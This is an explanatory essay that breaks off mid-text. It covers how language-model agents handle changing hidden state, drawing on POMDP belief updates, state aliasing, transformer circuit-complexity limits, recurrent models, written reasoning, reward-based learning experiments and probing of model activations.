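# Do language-model agents track state over long tasks, or act on cues in front of them?

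## What tracking state means for a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, carries out a task by taking actions and reading the results. Such agents write and test software, fill in web forms, operate phone applications and search for information, and a single task may take hundreds of actions. During the task, files move, colleagues edit the same document and prices change. The *state* is the set of facts about the environment and the task that determine what an action will do, whether or not the agent can currently see them. An agent tracks state if it has those facts right when its next action depends on them.

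Success at a task is weak evidence that an agent tracks state, because the page in front of it often shows the answer. Researchers have therefore also used proofs about what the networks can compute, measurements of their internal activity, and tests in which the current view is deliberately uninformative. All of this work relies on a few ideas about how agents run and what they could know.

### The agent loop

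Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLM stands for large language model). Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user's request goes into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the surrounding program, called the harness, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message.

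An *observation* is what the environment shows the agent at one step, such as a command's output or a screenshot. The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far. The *context* is the text and images that the model receives when it chooses its next action. In a short task, the context contains the whole history. In Codex, each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one.

In a long task, the model's context stops matching the full history of the task. Every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens (roughly, word fragments) it can handle in one call. For the newer Claude models the limit is a million, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Once a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness compacts it by replacing its items with a shorter list that represents them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that deliberately separates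 history from context. A log outside the model records every event, and the harness selects which parts enter the context. Anthropic's reason is that dropping material can be irreversible, and it is hard to know which tokens later turns will need.

### What persists between steps

The model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". A conversation continues because the developer's program resends the earlier messages, or because OpenAI's servers store them and add them to the new request. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, also don't change while it works. Some research systems have mechanisms that ordinary agents lack. For example, the system in *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) carries a fixed-size state from event to event and can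 use it to update weights.

Information from earlier steps persists only outside the model's weights. The text of the context lasts as long as the harness keeps it. An agent can also write notes to a file and read them back after the harness has cleared its context. Anthropic reports that Claude kept tallies and maps this way over thousands of game steps while playing Pokémon. The environment also persists without the agent having to record it. A folder that the agent made at step 4 is still there at step 200, and listing it takes one action, so an agent can often look a fact up instead of remembering it.

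Activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes from its input, persist in a more limited sense. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all these models, processes each token using only the text up to that point. Appending new text therefore doesn't change the results for the old text, and providers cache those results to save computation. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) counts such caches as "latent memory", in contrast to memory in readable text. The text determines everything in an ordinary prompt cache, so the model can recompute the cache from the same prompt if the provider deletes it. The cache could still matter for tracking state, because a network might compute the current state as it processes each event and store the result in those activations for use in processing later tokens.

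Some products keep a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers or acts (also called chain of thought), in the context, and others remove it. Anthropic's interface keeps earlier reasoning by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and strips it for their predecessors. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) found that stripping causes problems when ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude host the word-guessing game. A model may choose a secret word in its reasoning, but it no longer has the word once the interface discards that reasoning. At the next guess, it has to come up with another word that fits the letters on display.

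### Latent state and belief

The standard mathematics for acting on incomplete information comes from operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets it out for artificial intelligence. The simpler case, where nothing is hidden, is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*). The next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the agent sees the state and discounts rewards at a constant rate over an unlimited future, some fixed policy that uses only the current state is optimal, so remembering the past would not help.

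A *partially observable* Markov decision process has two further parts: a set of possible observations, and a function *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) giving the probability of observation *o* when action *a* has led to state *s*′. The state is now latent. The agent receives only observations that depend on it, and has to infer the rest. Kaelbling and colleagues give the agent a *belief state*, a probability *b*(*s*) for every state *s* it might be in. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief is

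*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*).

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor *O* gives more weight to states under which the new observation is likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Their example is a row of four squares with a goal in the third. The other three squares look identical, and the agent is equally likely to start in any of them. Each move has a 90% chance of going the intended way and otherwise goes the opposite way. The agent moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief is now 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and the probabilities become 10%, 16.4% and 73.6%. The agent has seen the same thing throughout, but it now has good reason to think it is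 at the far end and should turn round.

A correct belief state is a *sufficient statistic* for the history, which means that no further detail about past actions and observations would improve the agent's estimate of the present state or raise its expected reward. An agent can therefore act optimally by keeping only the belief, or it can keep the history and derive what it needs. Standard language-model agents keep the history. *PABU* (2026), which proposes a more compact alternative, describes them as conditioning on the full history in a growing prompt.

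### When one observation hides two states

A *snapshot policy* chooses each action using only the task and the current observation. It can be optimal when the observation includes everything the next action depends on, as in the fully observed case. For example, an agent needs no memory to act on a web form that shows all its completed fields and one button marked "Continue".

Choosing the right action becomes difficult when the current observation leaves out something the choice depends on. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) named this problem perceptual aliasing in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the clearest example, a robot that can see only what is in front of it. Whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it.

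*The GUI Is Not the State* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines *state aliasing* for software with a graphical interface and uses the definition to build a benchmark of paired histories in phone applications. State aliasing occurs when two histories end in the same observation, but the same next action would give different probabilities for what is observed next. Suppose an agent has moved a file in one history but not in the other, and has then returned to a home screen that looks the same in both. Opening the destination folder will show the file only in the first history. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term only for cases in which the system's internal state also fails to distinguish the two situations. Under the wider definition, aliasing is a property of the interface that an agent with a memory can overcome, whereas under the narrower one, the agent has already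 failed to tell the situations apart.

Two aliased cases have the same observation but different true outcomes, so no prediction from the observation alone can be right in both. The system gives the same output in each case, or the same probabilities if it chooses at random. If the two histories are equally likely and each determines its outcome, the best shared prediction gives each outcome a probability of one half. This leaves one bit of uncertainty, which knowing the history would remove. Liu and colleagues conclude that more training data or a larger model cannot help by itself, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the cases apart.

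The argument extends to actions only if the right action in one aliased situation is wrong in the other. In that case, a snapshot policy's probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations add up to at most one. It can always be right in one and always wrong in the other, or it can randomize and split its errors between them. Randomizing can help because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a fixed rule from observations to actions tends to get caught in loops, repeating the same action wherever situations look alike. Baldelli and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove their result about Hangman. If the public conversation fits two secret words, and some guess requires a different reply for each, then a model that sees only the conversation has one distribution of replies, which cannot match the correct reply for both words.

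Putting the history into the context removes this obstacle, but the model can still use the history incorrectly. Liu and colleagues divide a predictor's avoidable error into error from relevant history missing from the model's input and error from mistakes the model makes with the input it has. A complete history eliminates the first part but does not necessarily eliminate the second. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) presents a related criticism of agents that read their full history. An ideal agent would act the same way after any two histories that imply the same belief, whereas a language model's choices also vary with the order and wording of the record. This variation does harm when it leads the agent to replace a right action with a wrong one, but the standard is demanding, and a model can fall short of it harmlessly, for example by choosing between two equally good commands based on how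 someone phrased an earlier message.

### Carried state, recomputed state and surface cues

An agent that acts correctly in an aliased situation may have *carried* the state, meaning that it kept a representation of the situation and updated it with each event. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this in plain text. One model maintains a list of short claims about the environment, each labelled on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown", and revises the list after every observation. A second model chooses the action from the goal, the list and the latest observation, without seeing the full history.

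The agent may instead have *recomputed* the state by going back over the history when it had to make a decision. Or it may have followed a *surface cue*, a feature of the current context that usually goes with the right action but doesn't establish the state. A typical cue is the last value written down for some quantity. That value is correct until an event changes the quantity, after which it is outdated but looks the same.

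Carrying and recomputing are also rival accounts of how the network processes a single prompt. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used short texts in which objects go into and out of numbered boxes, ending with a question about one box. If a model builds up the state as it reads, its activations at the end of the text should encode the contents of every box. If it gathers the relevant facts only when the question names a box, those activations should encode only that box's contents.

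Carried and recomputed state lead to the same actions when nothing goes wrong, but they fail differently. If an agent carries its state forward and misses an update, the state stays wrong until something corrects it. If it recomputes the state from the history each time, an earlier mistake need not spread, but the work grows with the history, and recomputation becomes impossible once compaction has removed a relevant event. Relying on a surface cue takes almost no computation, but it works only while the cue happens to match the actual state.

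### An example with four locks

Take an agent in charge of four files, A, B, C and D. At the start it reads whether each is locked. Background events then begin. Each event picks one of the four files at random, reverses its lock, and announces which file it was without giving the new setting. The agent may move only unlocked files, so it needs the current locks. (Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran real models on a task much like this one.)

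An agent that relies on the last written value, which it read at the start, is wrong after *k* events with probability *q*ₖ, the probability that file A's lock then differs from that value. Each event reverses the lock with probability 1/4, so *q*ₖ₊₁ = ¾*q*ₖ + ¼(1 − *q*ₖ). Since *q*₀ = 0, *q*ₖ = (1 − 0.5ᵏ)/2. A slightly better agent might also use the newest announcement, reversing the written value if that announcement names A, but ignore the announcements in between. After *k* ≥ 1 events, it is wrong with probability *q*ₖ₋₁.

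| Events since the locks were read | Wrong about a given file, relying on the written value | Wrong, written value plus newest announcement | Wrong, counting every toggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 43.75% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 49.95% | 49.9% | 0% |

Counting works because each mention of A in the announcements reverses its lock, so the lock is as written at the start after an even number of mentions and the reverse after an odd number. An agent can do this with carried state, by flipping an entry in a table at each event, or with recomputed state, by counting the mentions of A in the log. An observer could not tell from the agent's actions alone which method it used.

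Some histories also produce the same answer whether the agent counts events or follows a cue. After the sequence A, C, A, the lock on A is back in its starting state, so an agent that ignored every announcement is right, but after A, C, D it is wrong. If each episode had only one event, the written value would be correct three times in four, and an agent that relied on the newest announcement would always be right.

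Whether relying on the cue is an error depends on what the history contains. If the announcements did not name the file, an agent could not determine the state of A's lock by counting. After three events, it should believe there is a 43.75% chance that the lock had changed, and the written value would be its best guess. Relying on that value is an error in the original example only because the announcements name the file, so the agent can count the changes to A.

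### Where the agent ends

Whether an agent "keeps state" depends partly on what counts as the agent. Anthropic describes the context window as a "working memory" for the model. On that view, the agent is the model plus its context, so an event announced at step 3 is still in its memory at step 50, and counting toggles from the log counts as remembering. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, treat the model alone as the agent. They argue that the model remains stateless and that added context merely carries text forward, so any apparent persistence depends on how someone curates, summarizes or truncates that text.

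The same agent can be described as tracking state or as acting on cues, depending on what counts as the agent, and neither description predicts what it will do. No ordinary agent keeps state if only the weights count, which leaves nothing to test, while every agent has the information if a complete log counts too, even an agent that ignores the log. Experiments can address the narrower question of whether an account of the current situation already exists in text or activations before a decision calls for it, and whether the action depends on that account.

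*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), which concerns systems that predict how an environment will change, proposes a related test. It would compare transformers that rely on context alone with systems that have a separate memory, in environments where hidden facts change and objects drop out of view. If the context-only systems did equally well both at recognizing places they had visited before and at using a cue long after it appeared, memory would amount to no more than longer context. The paper predicts that they will match the memory systems at recognizing revisited places but fail when a cue has to affect behavior thousands of steps later.

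## What a transformer can compute about a changing state

Working out a lock's setting in the four-file example is a *parity* problem, because the answer depends only on whether the number of reversals is odd or even. Parity is the simplest case of state tracking. In general, each event is a function that takes the old state to the new one, and composing these functions in order gives the current state.

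The order of updates doesn't matter in parity, but it does in most problems. Suppose five objects are in a row, ABCDE. Swapping the first two and then the second and third gives BCADE, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE. A coding agent faces this kind of problem when a script swaps the names of several files and the agent needs to know which contents each name now refers to. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) explains that theorists favor the version with five objects because many other tracking problems reduce to it. A method that composes permutations (rearrangements) of five objects can also simulate a finite automaton if the input is translated first. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol.

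### The limit on a single pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. At each layer, the activations for a token depend on the previous layer's activations for that token and the ones before it. Suppose the model computes the state after event 1 in its first layer. It can use that result to compute the state after event 2 in the second layer at the earliest, then the state after event 3 in the third, and so on. Updating the state one event at a time takes one layer per event, so a model with 80 layers could track at most 80 events this way. A longer sequence requires a method that combines many events in parallel.

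Complexity theory describes the limits of such parallel methods by studying circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, and so the number of steps that must happen one after another. *TC0* is the class of problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. The gates may take any number of inputs, and some are threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. In *NC1*, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds only a fixed amount of depth. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

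Parity is in TC0. One layer of threshold gates tests whether there were at least one, at least two, at least three reversals, and so on. The next layer finds the exact number *k*, for which "at least *k*" is true and "at least *k* + 1" is false, and a last gate outputs 1 if *k* is odd. The depth is the same for any number of events. Composing permutations of three objects is also in TC0. With five objects, the problem is as hard as anything in NC1, because Barrington proved in 1989 that every NC1 problem can be rewritten as a sequence of five-object permutations to compose. Five objects are harder because their permutations, unlike those of four or fewer, can't be broken down into a few stages of counting, each much like parity.

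*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a constant-depth threshold circuit (the kind that defines TC0) can simulate any fixed transformer whose internal numbers have a precision that grows at most logarithmically with the length of the text. If such a transformer could compose sequences of five-object permutations of every length in one pass, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, and the limit on transformers depends on that belief being correct.

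The limit on transformers depends on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 are different, and assumptions of this sort have become less secure. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, describes OpenAI's release in October of 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. He highlights a proof of the unique games conjecture, a full derandomization of logarithmic-space computation, and a faster method of matrix multiplication, but not a separation of TC0 from NC1. Proving that the two classes differ would make the limit unconditional, while proving them equal would remove the argument for it.

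### Shallow solutions

The limit applies when a single fixed model must handle sequences of every length. For sequences up to any given length, a model needs far fewer layers than there are events. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2023) proves that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton for *T* steps with a depth proportional to the logarithm of *T*, and that constant depth is enough for many automata. Such a shortcut skips the step-by-step simulation but, unlike a surface cue, still gives the exact answer. The constant-depth shortcuts that the paper's models learned were brittle, and got worse as training supplied fewer of the intermediate states. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time, stayed at 100% on the same automata.

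Li and colleagues trained some transformers from scratch and fine-tuned others to output the arrangement after each permutation in a sequence. They found that the models consistently learned one of two algorithms.

The first is the *associative algorithm*. It works because updates can be grouped in any way without changing the result, as long as they stay in order. For example, suppose the row ABCDE goes through four swaps: places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 1 and 3. Applied one at a time, they give BACDE, BCADE, BCAED and finally ACBED. The algorithm instead merges neighbouring swaps. The first two together move the object in place 1 to place 3, the one in place 2 to place 1, and the one in place 3 to place 2. The last two together exchange places 1 and 3 and exchange places 4 and 5. Merging these two results moves A from place 1 to 3 and back to 1, B from 2 to 1 to 3, and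 C from 3 to 2, while D and E trade places. This also gives ACBED, but after two rounds of merging instead of four updates.

In the network this happens for every event at once. The table gives the span of events whose combined effect the activations hold.

| After round | At event 1 | At event 2 | At event 3 | At event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |

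The span doubles with each round, so ten rounds cover 1,024 events. If each round took four layers, an 80-layer model could run 20 rounds and cover about a million events. So depth alone doesn't prevent a large model from tracking state exactly through the few hundred actions of a long agent task.

The second algorithm, which Li and colleagues call *parity-associative*, first computes the final arrangement's parity, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. Each of the four events above is one swap, so the parity is even, which eliminates 60 of the 120 possible arrangements, including BCAED. A few layers can compute parity for a sequence of any length. A merging process like the first algorithm's then identifies ACBED among the remaining 60.

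To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues worked out what measurements each would produce. With 16 events, a probe reading the third layer should find the correct state for about 3 of them if the model updates one event at a time, but for about 8 if it merges events. The team also ran models on two sequences that differed only in their first permutation, then copied activations from one run into the other to find how much of the sequence they had to replace at each layer to restore the first run's answer. Neither method found signs of one-at-a-time simulation. Which of the two remaining algorithms a model learned varied between training runs. Models with the plain associative algorithm generally converged faster and generalized better, while those with the second sometimes did much worse on long sequences. The team found the same algorithms in a preliminary test that gave the permutations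 as instructions in English.

These models' activations contain the current state at every event, but each position recomputes it from the history, sharing partial results with neighboring positions, rather than updating the previous state. A probe that reads the right state from the last layer would not reveal whether the model had recomputed the state or updated it.

### Recurrent and hybrid models

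A recurrent network updates a fixed-size internal state at each token, so it seems designed to carry state. Whether it can track permutations depends on the form of the update. In older networks, such as the LSTM, the new state is a nonlinear function of the old one, and training is slow because each step requires the result of the previous step. State-space models such as Mamba speed up training by making the update linear, and usually by multiplying each component of the state by its own number.

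Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that this choice gives these models the same limit as transformers. A fixed number of such layers can compute only functions in TC0, so on the same assumption these models cannot compose arbitrarily long sequences of five-object permutations either. Part of the reason is that multiplying by two numbers gives the same result in either order, whereas applying two permutations in a different order can give BCADE instead of CABDE. In their experiments, state-space models, like transformers, needed more layers as the sequences got longer, but an ordinary recurrent network needed only one.

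Newer designs loosen the restriction without giving up fast training. Tracking parity takes only one number that changes sign at each reversal, but standard Mamba multiplies by numbers between 0 and 1, which cannot change a sign. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2025) widened the range to include negative numbers, and the modified models learned parity. The same change to another design, DeltaNet, lets a single revision reflect the internal state, and a reflection in the right direction swaps two of the state's components. Any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps, so a layer that applies up to four reflections per token can represent every update in the five-object problem. A hybrid model, which mixes recurrent layers with the attention layers of a transformer, gains this ability only if its recurrent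 layers can make these richer revisions, because a fixed number of restricted recurrent layers combined with attention layers stays in TC0.

### Written reasoning adds serial steps

A transformer can also get around the limit by writing down the state as it changes. Suppose the model writes out the row after each event in the example: BACDE, BCADE, BCAED, ACBED. Each row becomes part of the input for the next token, so the first layer can read it directly, and the model only has to apply one swap to the latest row. That takes a small, fixed number of layers. Over 1,000 events, the model runs through all its layers at least 1,000 times in succession, so the number of serial steps grows with the task instead of being capped by the number of layers.

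Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, made the gain precise. If the written reasoning may grow in proportion to the input, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, and if it may grow polynomially, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. An agent's notes and messages work the same way for as long as the harness keeps them in the context. (How much serial computation a model can do without writing anything down, its *opaque serial depth*, also matters for anyone monitoring it.)

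The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them or that a real model copies each row correctly. If the model writes a wrong row, later steps build on it.

### Whether training finds the solution

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests whether networks learn to track a state when the only feedback is success or failure at the end. Allchin trained the networks with reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that precede a reward. The environment is a hidden automaton. At each step, either the network or chance picks the next symbol, usually with equal probability. The network sees every symbol but never the automaton's state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in a designated state.

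Because the experimenter knows the automaton, the best possible success rate follows by working backwards from the last step. For parity it is 75%: a network that knows the state wins whenever it picks the last symbol, which happens half the time, and wins half of the remaining episodes by luck. Random play wins 50%, or 0.67 of the optimum. Allchin scored reward on this scale and separately trained a probe to read the automaton's state from the network's activations. Most of the experiments used a small recurrent network, which, when trained directly to name the state, did so perfectly even on sequences four times longer than those in training. If it failed to learn the state from reward, lack of capacity was not the reason. (An ordinary transformer given the same direct training on parity fell to chance on longer sequences, although parity is in TC0.)

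What the networks learned from reward depended heavily on the training algorithm and the automaton. With a weak algorithm and five times the usual training, the score on counting modulo 3 rose from 0.51 to 0.95, and the probe began to detect the state. On parity, the same algorithm stayed at 0.67, exactly the random level, and the probe was at chance. A stronger algorithm did better on parity but recovered only part of the state.

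The best predictor of failure was whether the automaton is a *permutation automaton*, in which no symbol takes two states to the same next state. Parity is one, since a reversal takes "odd" and "even" to different states. An automaton that records only the latest symbol is not, because each symbol takes every state to the same next state. Among 153 randomly generated automata that Allchin had not used to find the pattern, the probe failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the other 50.

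Allchin offers a possible explanation. In parity, one random symbol after an early action makes both outcomes equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about whether the action was good. If the network picks each later symbol with probability *c* and has not yet learned to react to the symbols it sees, the learning signal from an action *s* steps before the end shrinks at least as fast as *cˢ*. With *c* = ½ and ten steps to go, the signal is at least 1,024 times smaller. A network that reacts to later symbols can escape this bound, so the bound can explain a slow start but doesn't prove that learning is impossible.

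A network trained with reward could also learn to rely on recent symbols and score well without learning the state, but this was rare, and most networks that had not learned the state did badly. Of the 106 automata on which the probe failed, only 2 had scores of at least 0.85, and the median score was 0.48. The reverse occurred on a task that required the sequence to end in 1000, where the probe could read the state easily but the score was only 0.41.

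A smaller experiment by Allchin applied the test to Qwen2.5 language models, which acted without written reasoning. The task was counting modulo 7 over eight steps. On this task, a policy that remembers one symbol can score at most 0.71 of the optimum, compared with 0.76 for two symbols and 0.96 for four. In six training runs of the 3-billion-parameter model, the score first settled between 0.47 and 0.68, which is consistent with a short-memory policy but does not establish one. Five runs then rose to between 0.95 and 1.05 (scores above 1 are sampling noise), but all five fell back, four of them to below random play.

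The language models never earned high reward without a readable state, partly because their state was readable before any training on the task. A probe read it with 87% accuracy at that point, against 14% by chance. In one run that had collapsed, the probe still read the state with 78% accuracy, although the model scored worse than random play. The models started out weaker on longer sequences. Even after direct training to name the state, they closed only 13% to 25% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy at 24 steps on counters modulo 3, 5 and 7. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

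### The claim of a deterministic horizon

Written reasoning removes the circuit limit, but models still have to use it reliably. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the architecture limits how reliably they can do so. They tested twelve models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The newest dates from November 2025. In the main task, the model gets a starting order and a target order of 8, 12 or 16 items and must turn the first into the second by swapping neighboring items. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. "Unaided" models wrote out each swap and the resulting order, while in another condition the model could call a solver.

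Unaided accuracy declined with depth, falling below 50% at depths ranging from 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 31 for o3-mini. On problems deeper than 20, the models solved 17% to 42% unaided and 76% to 94% with the solver.

| Fewest swaps needed | Unaided | Told the number of swaps | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 87.5% | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 51.4% | 92.1% |
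| 31–40 | 25.8% | 30.4% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 16.3% | 86.7% |
| Over 50 | 6.6% | 8.0% | 82.3% |

The task mixes tracking with search, because the model has to choose the updates itself. Of the failures that Guo and colleagues classified, 21% were cases of declaring success too early. However, these models also become less accurate with length on pure tracking, and the figures are similar. When GPT-4o had to simulate an automaton on a given input, its accuracy fell to 50% at 21 steps.

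Any process that makes independent errors at a constant rate will eventually fall below 50% accuracy, so a 50% crossing point does not imply a ceiling. Guo and colleagues found that a step following a correct step was wrong 3.1% of the time, and at that rate the chance of an error-free run falls to one half after 22 steps. With a tenth of the error rate, it would take more than 200. The data fit an error rate that rises with each step better than a constant one. In the fitted formula for GPT-4o, the error at step *i* is 0.02 + 0.001*i*, so the chance of *d* correct steps is at most about exp(−0.02*d* − 0.0005*d*²), which is one half at *d* = 22. But the formula was fitted to the same accuracy curve that it matches, so it describes how GPT-4o fails and does not show that a better-trained transformer must fail at the same depth.

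The architectural part of the argument is weaker still. Guo and colleagues calculate that one attention layer could distinguish about 2^18,425 states, whereas 16 items can be ordered in only about 2^44 ways. They conclude that total capacity is not the constraint and propose that attention spreads too thinly as the reasoning gets longer. Attention did spread out, and accuracy was lower where it did, but both change with depth anyway. By their own estimate, the measured spreading accounts for about 11% of the rise in error that the explanation requires. They also report that the horizon grows with the width of the network, but this result rests on four models, and the number of parameters fits the data equally well.

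The ceiling claim therefore depends largely on one fine-tuning experiment. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions of optimal length. Its accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points on problems of depth 10 or less, but by only 0.9 points on problems deeper than 20. As they acknowledge, this result could reflect either a limit of the architecture or a shortage of data. They also didn't test larger models or reinforcement learning.

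The solver comparison also doesn't isolate tracking. The solver returns the complete answer and the model has to copy it out, so the gap measures the benefit of handing over the whole problem. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) reports a fairer comparison on newer models, which had to write the code themselves. In the task, a hidden formula combines many small terms by parity. The model gets the first *g* terms and 32 examples of the formula's output, and has to identify the next term. To do that, it must work out what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel that contribution.

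With 15 known terms and no tools, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 solved 10 out of 10 problems and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 6. With 127 terms, each solved 3 out of 100. When they could run code, Sol solved 50 out of 50 and Opus solved 49. About half the terms are active in each example, so using all 32 examples means evaluating about 2,000 terms in a 127-term problem and up to 240 in a 15-term problem. The number of terms is therefore not comparable to a number of updates, and Sol made no fatal mistake in any of the ten 15-term problems. Newer models still lose accuracy on long exact computations, but the point where they fail depends on the task and the model, which is hard to reconcile with a universal horizon of 19 to 31 steps.

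Two small Qwen models needed to run code to solve problems, and having a working program in context was not enough. Koplow and colleagues let the models solve one problem with code, left the program in the context, and disabled execution for the next problem. Accuracy fell to 0.4% or less, about chance level, and three chances to revise the answer did not help.

### From worst cases to agent tasks

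The circuit results apply to the hardest sequences of updates, at unlimited length, when the answer must be exact. They do not give an error rate for a sequence of 50 events or show how often an agent's work contains hard sequences. Many ordinary events overwrite the earlier state instead of permuting it. If a colleague sets a price to 40, for example, the agent needs only the latest event that affects that price. Texts about objects moving between boxes, like those of Tang and colleagues, are often closer to this kind of problem than to the five-object problem.

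The little evidence on real workflows is consistent with this. Allchin extracted automata from seven logs of real processes, including procurement, hospital billing, loan applications and traffic fines. None was a permutation automaton, and the networks could learn all seven. Five of the automata had only two states, one of which the process never left once it got there. In the other two automata, the outcome depended only on the last few events. These automata are simplified versions of the workflows, and seven logs are too few to estimate how common hard cases are. Deployed software does contain some hard cases, such as the check digit on a product barcode, which depends on a running sum over all the digits. The probe stayed at chance on an automaton for that rule, which is a permutation automaton.

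Guo and colleagues also report crossing points between 19 and 30 for four models on realistic tasks involving software bugs, web navigation and database queries. They chose tasks that require tracking. The software bugs, for example, had to involve at least three variables and changes across at least two files. The results apply to an agent that works through such a problem in writing. An agent with access to the files could often run the program and print the variables instead.

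## What probes find in the activations

If a model tracks state across events, its activations should encode the current facts before it needs them to answer a question or make a decision. Researchers test for this with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a model's activations.

### How a probe works

At each layer, a transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Qwen3.5-9B. To test whether that list encodes whether file A is locked, a researcher runs the model on many histories, saves the list *h* at a chosen token and layer, and labels each one "locked" or "unlocked". A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers, *w* · *h* + *b*, and predicts "locked" if the result is positive. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labels while the language model stays fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on histories not used in training.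 For a fact with several possible values, the probe computes one sum per value and predicts the value with the largest sum.

The method became well known through experiments on board games. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on move sequences from the game Othello and used probes to recover the positions of the discs from its activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then showed that linear probes could also do this, and that editing the activations in the directions the probes used changed the network's predicted moves.

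A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how well guessing would do. Guessing is right half the time on an evenly split yes-or-no question, and one time in eight when there are eight equally likely answers. If a box holds three of 100 possible objects, a probe that calls every object absent is 97% accurate but finds none of the three. It therefore helps to report the probe's recall, the share of the objects in the box that it finds, and its precision, the share of its "present" answers that are right.

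A flexible enough probe can also memorize its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a *control task* with random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorizing them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, so a probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. When selectivity is that low, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains that nobody can tell whether the probe found the fact or exploited something unrelated. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tests, linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy, which is one reason to keep probes simple.

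A probe can be selective even when the answer is obvious from the text's wording. A word-count baseline checks for this by training a classifier on the text's word counts instead of the activations, usually giving rarer words more weight (TF-IDF). *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) made this comparison on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Word counts scored 0.90 at detecting toxic text. On sentiment, they scored 0.83 and a probe-based method scored 0.97, because word counts don't capture that "not bad" is praise. In the four-lock task, Mouseli and Moayedi's probes scored 0.79 and a word-count classifier scored 0.77, so most of what the probes found was also available from the words.

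### Seven boxes and one question

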